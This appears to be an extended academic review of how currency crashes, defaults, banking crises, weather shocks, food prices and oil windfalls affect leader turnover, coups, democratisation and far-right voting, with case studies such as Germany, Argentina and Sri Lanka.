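Frankel (2005), in *Contractionary Currency Crashes in Developing Countries*, identified 188 currency crashes in 103 countries from 1971 to 2003. He counted a crash when a currency lost at least 25% of its value in a year, fell at least 10 percentage points faster than in the year before, and had not crashed in the previous three years. He tracked leaders from the day after each devaluation, so he did not count those who had already lost office.

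*The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Borensztein and Panizza, 2008) examines governments that failed to repay their debts on the original terms. The table compares turnover after both kinds of crisis with turnover at other times. The finance official is usually the finance minister, but sometimes the head of the central bank.

| Who lost office | Period | After the crisis | Otherwise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
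| Chief executive, after a currency crash | 6 months | 19.1% | 11.6% | 1.6 |
| Chief executive, after a currency crash | 12 months | 27% | 20.5% | 1.3 |
| Finance official, after a currency crash | 12 months | 58.3% | 35.8% | 1.6 |
| Finance official, after any default | 12 months | 25.7% | 19.4% | 1.3 |
| Finance official, after a default on bonds | 12 months | 40.0% | 19.5% | 2.1 |

Chief executives' extra risk of losing office ends within six months of a crash. Of the leaders still in office at that point, about 10% left in the following six months, whether or not there had been a crash. Normal turnover among finance officials differs so much between the two studies that only the ratios are comparable.

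Frankel's figures do not separate lawful exits from unlawful ones, but he does break them down by regime. Within a year of a crash, 34 of 95 leaders in presidential democracies had lost office (36%), compared with 14 of 73 in non-democracies (19%). This suggests that crashes did not remove leaders mainly by provoking coups, since autocrats would then have lost office most often. However, autocrats probably lose office less often than average in normal times, so crashes may still have removed some of them.

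Borensztein and Panizza also list 22 defaults by democracies between 1980 and 2003. In 11 of them, the chief executive changed in the year of the default or the year after. That is about 1.4 times the normal rate, since about 37% of leaders would leave office within two years at Frankel's normal rate of 20.5% a year. Borensztein and Panizza report more than twice the normal rate because they compare a period of up to two years with Frankel's rate for one. With only 22 cases, the difference could be chance.

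Borensztein and Panizza found that ruling parties lost votes in 18 of the 19 defaults with election results, by 16 percentage points on average. Two Jamaican entries inflate that average. One party boycotted the 1983 election, so its support appears to fall from 41% to zero. Its rival won 90% that year almost unopposed, so its support then appears to fall to 43%. Without Jamaica, the average loss is 13 points. They do not compare these losses with those of governments that repaid their debts, which often lose votes too.

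BEROC, a Belarusian research institute, found in *Political Responsibility for Economic Crises* that only default on domestic debt raises the turnover of top politicians, probably because voters don't directly feel a default on foreign debt. This may be compatible with the results of Borensztein and Panizza, who found a clear effect for defaults on bonds, many of which domestic banks and savers may hold, but no significant effect for defaults on loans from international banks.

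None of these studies estimates how much a crisis multiplies the risk of irregular removal. If a currency crash raises irregular exits by the same proportion as all exits, a country with a 1% yearly risk of irregular removal would have a risk of about 0.8%, instead of 0.5%, in the six months after a crash.

### Why governments wait too long

Leaders who expect to lose their jobs over a default have a reason to put it off. Borensztein and Panizza show this with a simple model. If defaulting now costs the country *D*₀ and defaulting later costs a larger amount *D*₁, an attempt to avoid default is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than (*D*₁ − *D*₀) / *D*₁.

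Suppose a default would cost the country 10 now or 15 later, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of avoiding default exceeds one third. If that chance is 20%, the country should default at once, because waiting has an expected cost of 0.8 × 15, or 12. But if a leader loses his job after half of defaults, he has a 50% chance of keeping it if he defaults now and a 60% chance if he waits. A leader who cares only about his job will wait. Goemans described rulers in a losing war making the same kind of gamble.

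The effect of a default is hard to measure because governments delay it, and the economy is usually weak by the time they stop paying. Some of the political turnover that follows is therefore due to the slump. Unrest can also come before a default. In the model in *Tax Revolts and Sovereign Defaults*, revolts reduce the ruling party's chance of staying in power, which can raise the risk of default by making it more likely that a party more willing to default takes over.

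The timing of elections may bias the estimates the other way. Frankel notes that the crises in Mexico in 1994, South Korea in 1997 and Brazil in 1998–99 were at their worst soon after a national election. He also cites a finding that at least 70% of devaluations in democracies happened within two years of a change of government. A newly elected president is normally safe for several years, so comparing him with leaders at every stage of their terms understates the effect of the crash.

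Frankel tested two other explanations. Austerity imposed by the International Monetary Fund did not seem to be the cause. Leaders lost office within six months of a crash in 4 of 19 cases with an IMF programme (21%) and 16 of 73 without one (22%), though 19 cases are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Broken promises seemed to matter more. In a sample of 24 crashes, the leader lost office within a year in 4 of the 6 cases where the government had just promised not to devalue, and in 7 of the 18 where it had not.

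### Elections after banking crises

*Going to extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers 827 elections and 103 systemic banking crises in 20 rich countries from 1870 to 2014. It defines these crises as bank runs and losses severe enough to cause bankruptcies, forced mergers or state intervention. From 1919 on, the far-right vote averaged about 6% in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. The far left made no comparable gain.

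Part of that rise could reflect the recessions that often accompany banking crises. Funke and colleagues therefore compared recessions with and without a banking crisis, controlling for economic growth, inflation and lasting differences between countries. In recessions with a banking crisis, the far-right vote rose by about a third over five years, which would be two percentage points on a base of 6%. Ordinary recessions had little or no effect. The deepest recessions without a banking crisis, in which income per head fell by an average of 5.8% a year, did not produce similar results either.

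Funke and colleagues suggest in a 2015 summary of their work that voters excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock but blame a banking crisis on bad policy and favouritism. Bank bailouts are also unpopular. Street protest more than doubled after banking crises, as anti-government demonstrations nearly tripled and riots doubled. Governments' majorities shrank and parliaments split among more parties, especially after 1945. Most of these effects faded within ten years, although the number of parties stayed higher.

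Far-right gains are a poor measure of the danger to democracy. Funke and colleagues count both fascist parties and populist parties that accept elections as far-right, because many far-right parties moderated their programmes after the Second World War. No democracy among their 20 countries has broken down after a banking crisis since 1950. This is consistent with the finding that ordinary recessions roughly double the risk of breakdown, because that extra risk falls mainly on poor democracies.

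### From an empty treasury to a coup

A fiscal crisis reaches a government's supporters in stages. First the state loses income. Borensztein and Panizza found that growth was about 1.2 percentage points lower in each year a country was in default, and that the chance of a banking crisis was 14% in the year of a default or the year after, compared with 3% normally. New loans are hard to get, so the government has to decide whom to leave unpaid. If it prints money instead, soldiers' and officials' wages buy less every month.

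The government then cuts subsidies, pensions and public wages, which turns the public against it. In a democracy, people can express that anger at the next election. Finally, the government's backers split, with allied parties leaving the coalition or commanders refusing to defend the president.

Unpaid soldiers and a split among the government's backers are warning signs of a coup, because a coup requires people inside the state who command troops. Austerity alone is more likely to lead to a lost election. The evidence for this distinction is indirect, since neither Frankel nor Borensztein and Panizza measured military pay. Gassebner and colleagues found that government crises predicted coups more reliably than general strikes did, and Sierra Leone's junior officers had gone without proper pay before their 1992 coup.

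Austerity can still lead to a coup if it brings out crowds that the army will not suppress. Frankel mentions Sudan, where riots over cuts to food subsidies contributed to the overthrow of President Gaafar Nimeiri in 1985. The army, led by his own defence minister, removed him.

Ecuador had a banking crisis, a debt default, a currency crash and a coup in under a year. President Jamil Mahuad froze bank deposits in March 1999 and defaulted on the country's bonds that September. In January 2000, with the currency collapsing, he announced that Ecuador would adopt the US dollar. Within two weeks, a group of colonels had joined indigenous protesters in occupying Congress and declaring a junta. The high command withdrew its support from Mahuad, then handed power to his elected vice-president within a day, so the coup did not end the regime.

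Soldiers forced only one of the 11 changes of leader in Borensztein and Panizza's list, the fall of Mahuad. That is one of 22 cases, or 4.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 23%. Frankel also cites nine coup attempts after devaluations between 1950 and 1971, but no rate can be calculated without the number of devaluations.

Studies that look only at the period just after a crisis can miss slower damage. Peru's government defaulted in 1984 and was still in default in April 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's support. He had won office in 1990, at the height of hyperinflation. Peru also faced a brutal insurgency, so the economy was only one of his justifications. But the sequence fits Krishnarajan's finding that high inflation and long slumps are more dangerous than sudden debt or currency crises.

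### Germany in 1923 and 1931

The timing does not support the common belief that the hyperinflation of 1923 brought Hitler to power. The government stabilised the currency in November 1923, more than nine years before he became chancellor. A list that included the banned Nazi party won 6.5% of the vote in May 1924, when memories of the inflation were fresh, but only 3% that December. The Nazis won 2.6% in 1928. Their breakthrough came in 1930, when they won 18.3% while prices were falling.

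Germany's hyperinflation coincided with several attempts to seize power by force. In October 1923 a paramilitary unit linked to the army mutinied at Küstrin, east of Berlin, and Communists rose in Hamburg. In November Hitler tried to start a national revolution from Munich. All three attempts failed within days because the army's leaders and the police did not join them. President Ebert had given the army's commander emergency powers, and the commander returned them the following February. The French and Belgian occupation of the industrial Ruhr region, which began in January 1923, also contributed to the unrest. The government had printed money to support workers who refused to cooperate with the occupiers.

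The inflation may still have helped Hitler indirectly. It wiped out many people's savings and damaged their trust in the parties of the centre. Fear of another inflation was also one reason Brüning's government kept cutting spending during the Depression.

The evidence on the political effects of Germany's 1931 banking crisis is much stronger. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on bank branches and on which firms borrowed from which banks to compare German cities with different exposure to Danatbank, whose failure was central to the crisis. The Nazi vote rose more in cities with greater exposure. The effect was stronger in cities with a history of anti-Semitism. After 1933, pogroms and deportations were also more frequent in places that the bank's failure had affected.

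Before the crisis, the cities exposed to Danatbank resembled the others, and *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* finds no sign that their politics were already on a different path. It is therefore unlikely that Danatbank just happened to lend in places that were turning to the Nazis anyway. The failure of Dresdner Bank, another large bank, produced few extra Nazi votes. Nazi propaganda had singled out Danatbank, which had a Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, and had not attacked Dresdner Bank in the same way. Financial distress seems to have helped the Nazis most where their propaganda had already given voters someone to blame.

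A comparison between cities cannot show how many votes the banking crisis won for the Nazis nationally, because the crisis also hurt cities with no link to Danatbank. Votes alone also do not explain Hitler's appointment, because the Nazis had lost votes in the last election before he was appointed.

### Argentina in 2001 and Sri Lanka in 2022

Argentina's president, Fernando de la Rúa, cut public salaries to keep up debt payments and lost control of Congress in October 2001. In December the government limited bank withdrawals, and looting and mass protests followed. De la Rúa declared a state of siege and resigned the next day, 20 December, after police killed protesters. His interim successor announced the default three days later and lasted a week. Congress then chose Eduardo Duhalde, who governed until an elected president took over in 2003.

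The army stayed out of Argentina's crisis. Its last dictatorship had ended in disgrace in 1983 after defeat in the Falklands, and the opposition did not need soldiers because it controlled Congress, which chose the successor. Argentina also shows how much the results depend on the date from which a study measures a leader's survival. Borensztein and Panizza count a change of leader, even though de la Rúa fell before the default. Under Frankel's rule, the leader counts as having survived, because the peso crashed in January 2002 under Duhalde, who stayed in office for more than a year.

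Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency in 2022, suspended payments on its foreign debt in April and defaulted in May. Fuel and medicine were scarce, and protests forced out the prime minister, Mahinda Rajapaksa, in May. In July a crowd occupied the residence of his brother, President Gotabaya Rajapaksa, who fled abroad and resigned. Parliament elected Ranil Wickremesinghe to finish the term, and the army obeyed him. In 2024 he lost the presidential election to Anura Kumara Dissanayake, a left-wing candidate who had won about 3% of the vote in 2019.

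Both presidents resigned and their successors took office by constitutional means, but neither would have left when he did without crowds in the streets. A dataset could reasonably record such an exit as regular or as the result of a revolt. Since crowds often force leaders out during financial crises, how these exits are recorded can noticeably change the estimated risk of irregular removal, even when the regime itself is never in much danger.

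## Food prices, export prices and rainfall as tests of economic shocks

Droughts, heat and swings in world prices cause slumps that do not result from a country's own politics. Studies of these slumps find that a temporary fall in income makes coups, forced changes of leader and moves to democracy more likely. They estimate effects several times larger than ordinary comparisons of good and bad years do. The direction of the effects is more certain than their size, because weather can affect politics in ways other than through income.

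### Why researchers use weather and world prices

Tunisia's economy grew by about 5% a year from 2004 to 2009 and by 2.5% in 2009–2010, before mass protests began, according to *Macro Shocks, Regulatory Quality and Costly Political Action* (Dorsch, Dunz and Maarek, 2012). It shrank by 1.8% in the year the protests brought down President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. The slowdown may have helped cause the revolution, but the revolution surely caused part of the contraction.

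Researchers use rainfall and world commodity prices as instruments for income because no government can cause a drought and few countries sell enough of anything to move its world price. In *Economic Growth and Political Survival*, Burke (2011) combined the world prices of 50 commodities into an index for each country, weighted by what the country exported in 1995. Because the weights never change, a government's later decisions about what to export cannot affect the index. He left out Saudi Arabia, which can influence the price of oil. His other instruments were rainfall, temperature and economic growth in the countries that buy each country's exports.

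### From rainfall to income to democracy

Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, studied sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004. They first estimated how rainfall affects income:

log *y* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *f* + *γ* × log *R*

Here *y* is a country's income per head in year *t* and *R* is its rainfall. The terms *a* and *b* × *t* are the country's baseline and trend, and *f* covers anything that affected the whole region that year. Among the 700 country-years without democracy, *γ* was 0.095, so 10% less rain lowered income by just under 1%.

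They then replaced income with a measure of whether the country became a democracy. After 10% less rain, the chance of a transition about a year later was 1.25 percentage points higher. The same drop in rain lowered income by 0.95%, so a temporary 1% fall in income raises the yearly chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy by about 1.3 points (1.25 / 0.95), from an average of 3.6% to 4.9%.

The 95% interval for the effect of 10% less rain runs from 0.1 to 2.4 points. The interval for the effect of income is wider because the link between rain and income is also uncertain. It runs from about 0.1 to 6 points in a rough calculation that treats the errors in the two estimates as unrelated.

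Brückner and Ciccone also estimate that a recession caused by low rainfall raises the chance of a transition by 23.5 percentage points. At most, this estimate applies to such recessions, not to recessions in general. They count every year in which income is below its trend as a recession, which should be about half of all years. If all these recessions had an effect of 23.5 points, the average transition rate would be at least 12%, but it is 3.6%.

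If rainfall affects democratic transitions through income, its effect should be largest in countries that depend most on farming. In the more agricultural half of the countries, where farming made up 44% of the economy on average, 10% less rain raised the chance of a democratic transition by 2.1 percentage points. In the other half, where farming averaged 18%, rain had no significant effect on income or democracy. This supports Brückner and Ciccone's interpretation only weakly, because the estimate for the less agricultural countries was still 0.8 points and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

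They explain the result with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In a slump, people have less to lose by protesting. A ruler can promise them better policies, but they know he can break the promise once the economy recovers and they have more to lose again. He therefore has to give up some of his power, for example by allowing free elections. Madagascar held free elections after a severe drought in 1990, and Mali did so in 1992, also after a drought. Many African governments held elections in those years because the Cold War had ended, but the term *f* removes influences that the whole region shared.

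Dorsch and colleagues propose a different reason for protest in hard times: citizens cannot see how corrupt their ruler is, but an unusually bad year makes them suspect serious corruption. In data on autocracies from 1960 to 2007, weather-driven slumps led to more mass protest only where business regulation was bad. They take bad regulation as a sign that the ruler's friends were profiting from it.

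The link between slumps and democracy also appears outside Africa. Burke and Leigh (2010), in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, used weather and commodity prices to study it in 154 countries from 1963 to 2007. According to Good Authority's *Drought and Democratization* (2010), they estimated that a recession that cuts an autocracy's growth by 6 percentage points makes significant democratic reform 8 percentage points more likely in the next year. The effect came from weather shocks, while commodity prices had no detectable influence on democracy. Neither kind of shock made democracies more likely to slide back toward autocracy.

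Researchers have found that autocracies hit by low rainfall were more likely to be democracies three, five and ten years later, which suggests that a drought can do more than bring forward a change that was coming anyway. *Rainfall, Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization* discusses two theories in which a temporary shock can have such a lasting effect.

Climate disasters may weaken existing democracies. *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, argues that repeated disasters turn people against democratic government, that some then try to force change outside elections, and that governments crack down on them. The African data do not support this for ordinary droughts, since low rainfall was followed, if anything, by fewer returns to autocracy. But Brückner and Ciccone had only 255 country-years of democracy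 to study, and a dry year is milder than a series of disasters.

### Coups and changes of leader

Kim (2016), in *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, estimated the effect of growth on coup attempts in two ways, using four GDP datasets and Powell and Thyne's list of coups. He reported the figures in Good Authority. In ordinary comparisons, a drop in growth of 6 to 8 percentage points was associated with a rise of 0.08 to 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a coup attempt. When he used only the changes in growth caused by rainfall and temperature, the same drop raised the chance by 9 to 11 percentage points, and this result was statistically significant in all four datasets.

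Kim blames part of the gap on errors in GDP data. The correlations between the four measures of growth were only 0.49 to 0.78. If the errors in each dataset were independent, correlations like these would mean that an ordinary estimate is between half and three quarters of its true size. But Kim's weather estimates are at least 15 times as large as his ordinary ones. The datasets probably share some errors, since they draw on the same national accounts, but these would have to be enormous to explain the rest. Reverse causation makes the gap harder to explain, because coups reduce growth, which should make the ordinary estimate too large.

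His other explanation is that plotters respond differently to temporary and lasting slumps. Both kinds make a government easier to overthrow, but a lasting slump also reduces what plotters would gain from taking over. A drought usually depresses income only briefly, whereas a change in the oil price can affect it for years. Kim found that growth shocks caused by oil prices had little effect on coups, which fits this argument. Ordinary comparisons mix the two kinds of slump, so they could show a weak effect even if temporary slumps make coups more likely.

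The weather estimate is still too large to apply everywhere. Coup attempts happen in fewer than one in twenty country-years, so by this estimate a drop in growth of 6 to 8 points would roughly triple the risk, and an equal rise would push it below zero, which is impossible.

Burke studied leaders' exits in 160 countries from 1963 to 2001. At least one leader lost office in 773 of 4,742 country-years, and the first exit was irregular in 169 of those years (3.6% of all country-years). Using all his instruments together, he found that each percentage point of lost growth raised the yearly chance of an irregular exit by 0.5 percentage points and of a regular one by 0.9. Because irregular exits are rarer, their risk rose proportionally more, by about 14% compared with 7%. A five-point fall in growth would raise the risk of an irregular exit from 3.6% to about 6%, or 1.7 times as high.

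Burke's estimate roughly agrees with Kim's. About half of all coup attempts succeed, so Kim's estimate implies that each point of lost growth raises the risk of a successful coup by about 0.7 points, which is within Burke's margin of error.

The table puts the estimates on the same scale. The dashes mark results that Kim and Good Authority reported without an interval.

| Outcome | Study | Cause of the slump | Added yearly risk per point of lost growth | 95% interval |
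|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy becomes a democracy | Brückner and Ciccone | Rainfall | 1.3 points | about 0.1 to 6 |
| Significant reform in an autocracy | Burke and Leigh | Weather | 1.3 points | – |
| Coup attempt | Kim | Rainfall and temperature | about 1.4 points | – |
| Any exit of a leader | Burke | Weather and the world economy | 1.3 points | 0.1 to 2.5 |
| Irregular exit of a leader | Burke | Weather and the world economy | 0.5 points | −0.1 to 1.1 |

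Burke found that slow growth threatened autocrats about as much as elected leaders. Each percentage point of lost growth raised a leader's chance of losing office by 1.2 percentage points in autocracies and 1.3 in democracies, although autocrats normally lose office less than half as often. Autocrats may survive some slumps by force, since Burke also found more purges of opponents in years of weak growth. His overall result came mostly from changes in world prices and trading partners' growth. When he used rainfall or temperature alone, the estimates had the same sign but were smaller and not statistically significant.

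Dell, Jones and Olken (2012), in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth*, found a much clearer effect of heat in data on 125 countries from 1950 to 2003. In poor countries, a year that was 1°C warmer raised the chance of an irregular change of leader by 4.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 6.9), almost doubling the usual 4.5%. Heat had no effect on changes of leader in rich countries, and rainfall had none in either group. A country's temperature differs from its average by a degree only about once in 15 years. A more typical hot year is half a degree warmer than average, which would add about 2.2 points.

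Income probably explains only part of this effect. An extra degree also lowered growth in poor countries by about 1.3 points. If lost growth were the whole explanation, each point lost would add 3.4 points of risk, seven times Burke's estimate. Dell and colleagues do not claim that lower output causes the effect, and they cite evidence that riots are more common in hot weather.

### Export prices and civil war

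Export prices help explain leaders' exits, but they seem not to start wars. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (2014), Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found that changes in the prices of developing countries' exports had no effect on the outbreak of new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and the countries already at high risk. Rising prices were weakly linked to shorter and less deadly wars. Their finding on outbreaks contradicts Brückner and Ciccone (2010), who found that falling commodity prices made civil war more likely to break out in sub-Saharan Africa.

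Bazzi and Blattman's result is consistent with theory, because a rise in export prices has opposing effects on civil war. Better-paid workers have less reason to join a rebellion, and the government has more money to fight one, but control of the state also becomes more valuable. These effects could cancel out for civil war while prices still clearly affect whether leaders stay in office, since leaders can also fall after a lost election or a cabinet revolt. When export prices fall, a forecaster can therefore raise the estimated risk that a leader loses office, but has little reason to raise the estimated risk of a new civil war. Oil needs separate treatment, because much of the money from a boom goes directly to the ruler.

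### Food prices and unrest

Higher food prices hurt people who buy food and help those who sell it, so a country's GDP may barely change while city residents, who are best placed to threaten the government, become poorer.

*Food Prices and Political Instability* (Rabah Arezki and Markus Brückner, 2011) covers more than 120 countries from 1970 to 2007. In low-income countries, higher international food prices led to more demonstrations, riots and civil conflict, and weakened democratic institutions. They had no significant effect in high-income countries. Drought had the opposite effect on democracy in Africa, and food prices may explain the difference. Brückner and Ciccone found no significant effect of rainfall on consumer prices, so the droughts probably worked by reducing farm incomes rather than by making food more expensive in cities.

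Unrest can raise food prices by disrupting harvests and trade. To deal with this, Marc Bellemare used natural disasters as an instrument for food prices in *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest* (2015). Using monthly data from 1990 to 2011, he found that high prices caused unrest but volatile prices did not.

The effect also depends on the type of regime. In *Global Food Prices, Regime Type, and Urban Unrest in the Developing World*, Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard (2015) examined 55 cities in 49 African and Asian countries from 1961 to 2010. They found that high world food prices led to more protests and riots in democracies than in autocracies. Democracies give people more freedom to protest, and autocracies tend to keep food cheap for city dwellers at farmers' expense.

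Calm in an autocracy during a price spike may therefore last only as long as the government can pay for subsidies, as in Sudan before the riots of 1985. But these three studies mainly measure unrest, and none estimates how much a price spike multiplies the risk of a coup.

### Does weather act only through income?

Heather Sarsons (2015) tested the assumption that rainfall affects conflict through incomes, using data from India, in *Rainfall and Conflict*. Dams supply irrigation water to the districts downstream of them, so incomes there depend much less on rain. If rainfall affected riots through incomes, it should have had little effect on riots there. Sarsons found that it predicted riots there just as well as elsewhere. Brückner and Ciccone's comparison of more and less agricultural countries relies on the same logic, and it found the result they expected, though not strongly.

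Jonathan Mellon goes further in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, which lists nearly 200 variables that studies have linked to weather, any of which could be another way that rain affects politics. Economists have used rainfall to isolate the effect of urban protest on coup attempts in 39 sub-Saharan African countries. That requires rain to affect coups only through protest, while Kim's method requires it to affect them only through income. Both assumptions can hold only if rain affects protest solely through income. Kim does find that protest accounts for part of the effect of slumps on coups.

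Brückner and Ciccone name two ways that low rainfall could affect politics other than by reducing income. Floods block roads, so dry weather may make it easier to organise against the government. Drought also leads rural families to send their young men to the cities, where protest is easier. If this migration caused 0.5 of the 1.25 points in their estimate, the effect of a 1% fall in income would be 0.75 / 0.95, or 0.8 points instead of 1.3.

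They reply that low rainfall still leads to democratic change, whatever the route. They also found no significant effect of rainfall on government spending or military spending, although their military data were limited. Burke found no sign that his instruments changed the number of protests. His estimates were also broadly similar whether he used the prices of a country's exports or economic growth in the countries that buy them, which would be a coincidence if each instrument affected politics through a separate route.

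Researchers also disagree about how to measure a drought. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) linked civil conflict in Africa to changes in rainfall from one year to the next. Antonio Ciccone objected in a 2011 comment that such a change is not the same as a drought. If rainfall is normally 1,000 millimetres and one year brings 1,300, the return to 1,000 is a fall of 23%, even though rainfall is back to normal. He argued that the apparent effect of low rainfall came from unusually high rainfall two years before the conflict. *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, published in the same issue as Ciccone's comment, defended the original finding. Dell and colleagues reproduced that finding, but it disappeared when they used a wider set of countries and a different model.

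The objection also applies to Burke's rainfall instrument, which measures the change in rainfall from the previous year. It does not apply to Brückner and Ciccone's main results, because they compare rainfall with each country's trend. When they used yearly changes instead, the effect on democracy was positive, negative or insignificant, depending on how they measured democracy.

Another problem is that the main gauge-based rainfall dataset had 40 stations in the average African country in the 1960s but only 8 after 2000. Brückner and Ciccone found no significant link between that dataset's rainfall figures and income for 1980–2004, so they relied on estimates that also use satellite data. Dell and colleagues used the gauge-based dataset, which may be one reason they found no effect of rainfall on changes of leader.

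### Which findings stand

The findings about weather itself are the most secure, because they do not depend on how weather affects politics. Hot years make irregular changes of leader more likely in poor countries, and low rainfall makes democratic transitions more likely in agricultural African autocracies. The evidence that slow growth endangers leaders is also fairly good, because it comes mainly from world prices and trade rather than from weather. The finding that low rainfall starts civil wars is the weakest, because it depends on the sample and the measure of rainfall.

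How much a slump raises the risk of a coup remains unclear. The average estimate by Gassebner and colleagues is that a five-point fall in growth raises the yearly risk by 0.9 percentage points, while Kim's estimate is about 7. The lower figure is suitable for a rich country or a lasting decline. A higher figure is justified for a sudden, temporary slump in a poor farming country, though probably not as high as Kim's, because his estimate may include effects of weather unrelated to income.

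## Oil and mineral windfalls and the survival of autocrats

An oil boom suddenly gives the state money that it did not have to collect from its people. Such windfalls seem to help autocrats stay in power, mainly by making it harder for rival autocrats to replace them. When a country's own oil income rises well above its usual level, the risk of that kind of takeover falls by about a third. Researchers still disagree about whether oil also holds back democracy, and oil's effect on coups depends on where it is located.

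### How oil money could protect a ruler

Researchers propose three ways oil helps autocrats stay in power. First, a government funded by oil can leave its citizens largely untaxed, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how it spends. *Oil discoveries and democracy* describes this rentier effect as the most common argument linking oil to weaker democracy. Second, oil money pays for patronage, such as jobs, subsidies and bribes for voters. Third, it pays for the police and soldiers who carry out repression. But the same money makes office more valuable, so rivals have more reason to try to seize it.

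Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, set the prize against the ruler's spending in a simple model. A ruler receives an income *A* in each period and spends *B* of it on staying in power, by anything from buying votes to violence. A rival who challenges him succeeds with probability

*p* = *Ω* × *e*^(−*δB*)

where *Ω* is the chance of success against a ruler who spends nothing and *δ* is how well the spending works. Holding office is worth

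*V* = (*Θ* + *A* − *B*) / (1 − *β*(1 − *p*))

where *Θ* is the value of power for its own sake and *β* is the weight people give to the next period.

A ruler who spends anything keeps spending until one more unit adds only one unit of expected future benefit, which happens when *β* × *δ* × *p* × *V* = 1. The rival's expected gain from a challenge is *β* × *p* × *V*, so it equals 1/*δ* regardless of how much oil the country has. The table illustrates this with invented values (*β* = 0.9, *Ω* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.5, *Θ* = 1).

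| Resource income | Spending on staying in power | Chance that a challenge succeeds | Value of holding office | Rival's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 15% | 15 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 5% | 44 | 2.0 |

With an income of 1, office is not worth protecting, so the ruler accepts a fair contest, which Caselli and Tesei treat as democracy. When income doubles from 5 to 10, the value of office nearly triples but a rival's chance of winning it falls by two-thirds. Rivals therefore have as much reason to mount a challenge as before, but far fewer succeed. The two effects cancel exactly because of the formula for *p*. Rivals in the model also have no money of their own, and one who could capture some of the wells would do better.

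### Price booms in autocracies and democracies

Caselli and Tesei tested the model on 131 countries from 1962 to 2009. They identified each country's main export commodity, which was oil in 30 countries and coffee in 11, and measured windfalls by changes in its world price over the previous three years. The outcome was each country's Polity score, which runs from −10 for extreme autocracy to +10 for full democracy. They compared each country with itself over time and removed worldwide trends. The results held when they left out OPEC members and other large producers.

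Price rises had no detectable effect on democracies, but they made autocracies more autocratic, especially the weaker ones. Caselli and Tesei calculate that a 10% price rise eventually lowers the score of a weak autocracy (−2) by 1.65 points and that of a more consolidated one (−6) by 0.8.

These long-run figures are misleading because they come from dividing the first-year effect by the rate at which scores drift back towards normal. That calculation is correct only if prices keep rising by an extra 10% every year. On the same estimates, a single 10% rise lowers the weak autocracy's score by only about 0.1 points.

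Kazakhstan is one of their examples. The oil price doubled in three years, and in 2002 President Nursultan Nazarbayev introduced a law that cut the number of legal parties from 19 to 8. The country's score fell from −4 to −6. The average estimate implies a fall of only about half a point after such a boom, so either Kazakhstan reacted unusually strongly or something else caused most of the change. A lower score also does not show that the ruler became safer. Testing that requires data on how regimes end.

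### Which kind of breakdown oil prevents

*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) uses data on 114 countries from 1947 to 2007. In an average year, 2.4% of autocracies gave way to a new autocracy and 2.2% to a democracy. Wright and colleagues separated each country's average oil income from its deviations from that average, so they could compare the same autocracy in years of lower and higher oil income.

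When a country's oil income was one standard deviation above its average, the odds that rival autocrats would take over were about 0.68 times the usual level (95% interval 0.50 to 0.92). That would lower a yearly risk from 2.4% to 1.6%, and the ten-year risk from 22% to 15%. The odds of democratisation barely changed (0.96 times the usual level), but the interval runs from 0.63 to 1.46, so it is still possible that oil protects autocrats equally well against rivals and democratisation.

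Comparisons between countries, by contrast, show that autocracies with high average oil income were less likely to become democracies than those with little oil, but no less likely to fall to rival autocrats. Oil-rich countries may have had other lasting obstacles to democracy. Alternatively, the effect of oil may take decades to appear, so comparing one year with another would miss it.

Wright and colleagues also found that oil income raised military spending in dictatorships. They suggest that the spending deters the coups that can end a regime, although it could just as well give officers the means to stage one.

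### Large discoveries

Oil discoveries are better than price changes for detecting a slow effect. Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, compared countries that found oil at different times and in different amounts. Discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below trend after three decades. If the effect is proportional to size, a field of one billion barrels would lower it by about 0.2 points.

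The effect was larger where the oil was of high quality and cheap to extract, which fits the idea that profit matters rather than oil itself. The estimate became less precise when Tsui measured discoveries per person. He suggests that politicians may care about the total amount, as they would if they expected to keep much of it.

Oil discoveries depend on luck and on where governments let companies explore. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy 2015) therefore used the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form, as an instrument for oil production. Cassidy found that oil made countries richer but held back democracy, increased corruption and weakened the state's capacity to raise taxes. The study found no evidence that oil increased coup attempts, purges or civil conflict. These comparisons between countries are valid only if basins affect politics solely through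 oil.

### The dispute over the resource curse

Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reject comparisons between countries because something in a country's past could explain both its oil dependence and its dictatorship. They instead followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found that growing dependence on resources was not associated with a loss of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

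Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined the same data and models. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries nationalised the industry or otherwise took control of the income. Oil income began to help their rulers stay in power only after that. Averaging over a very long period would hide this change, because it mixes many years in which rulers received little with a few decades in which they received a great deal.

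Wright and colleagues' data give this account some support. Oil-rich autocracies were clearly less likely to democratise after 1979, but not clearly so before. Oil also protected rulers against rival autocrats more strongly after 1979. However, chance could explain either difference between the two periods, so these data do not show when the effect began.

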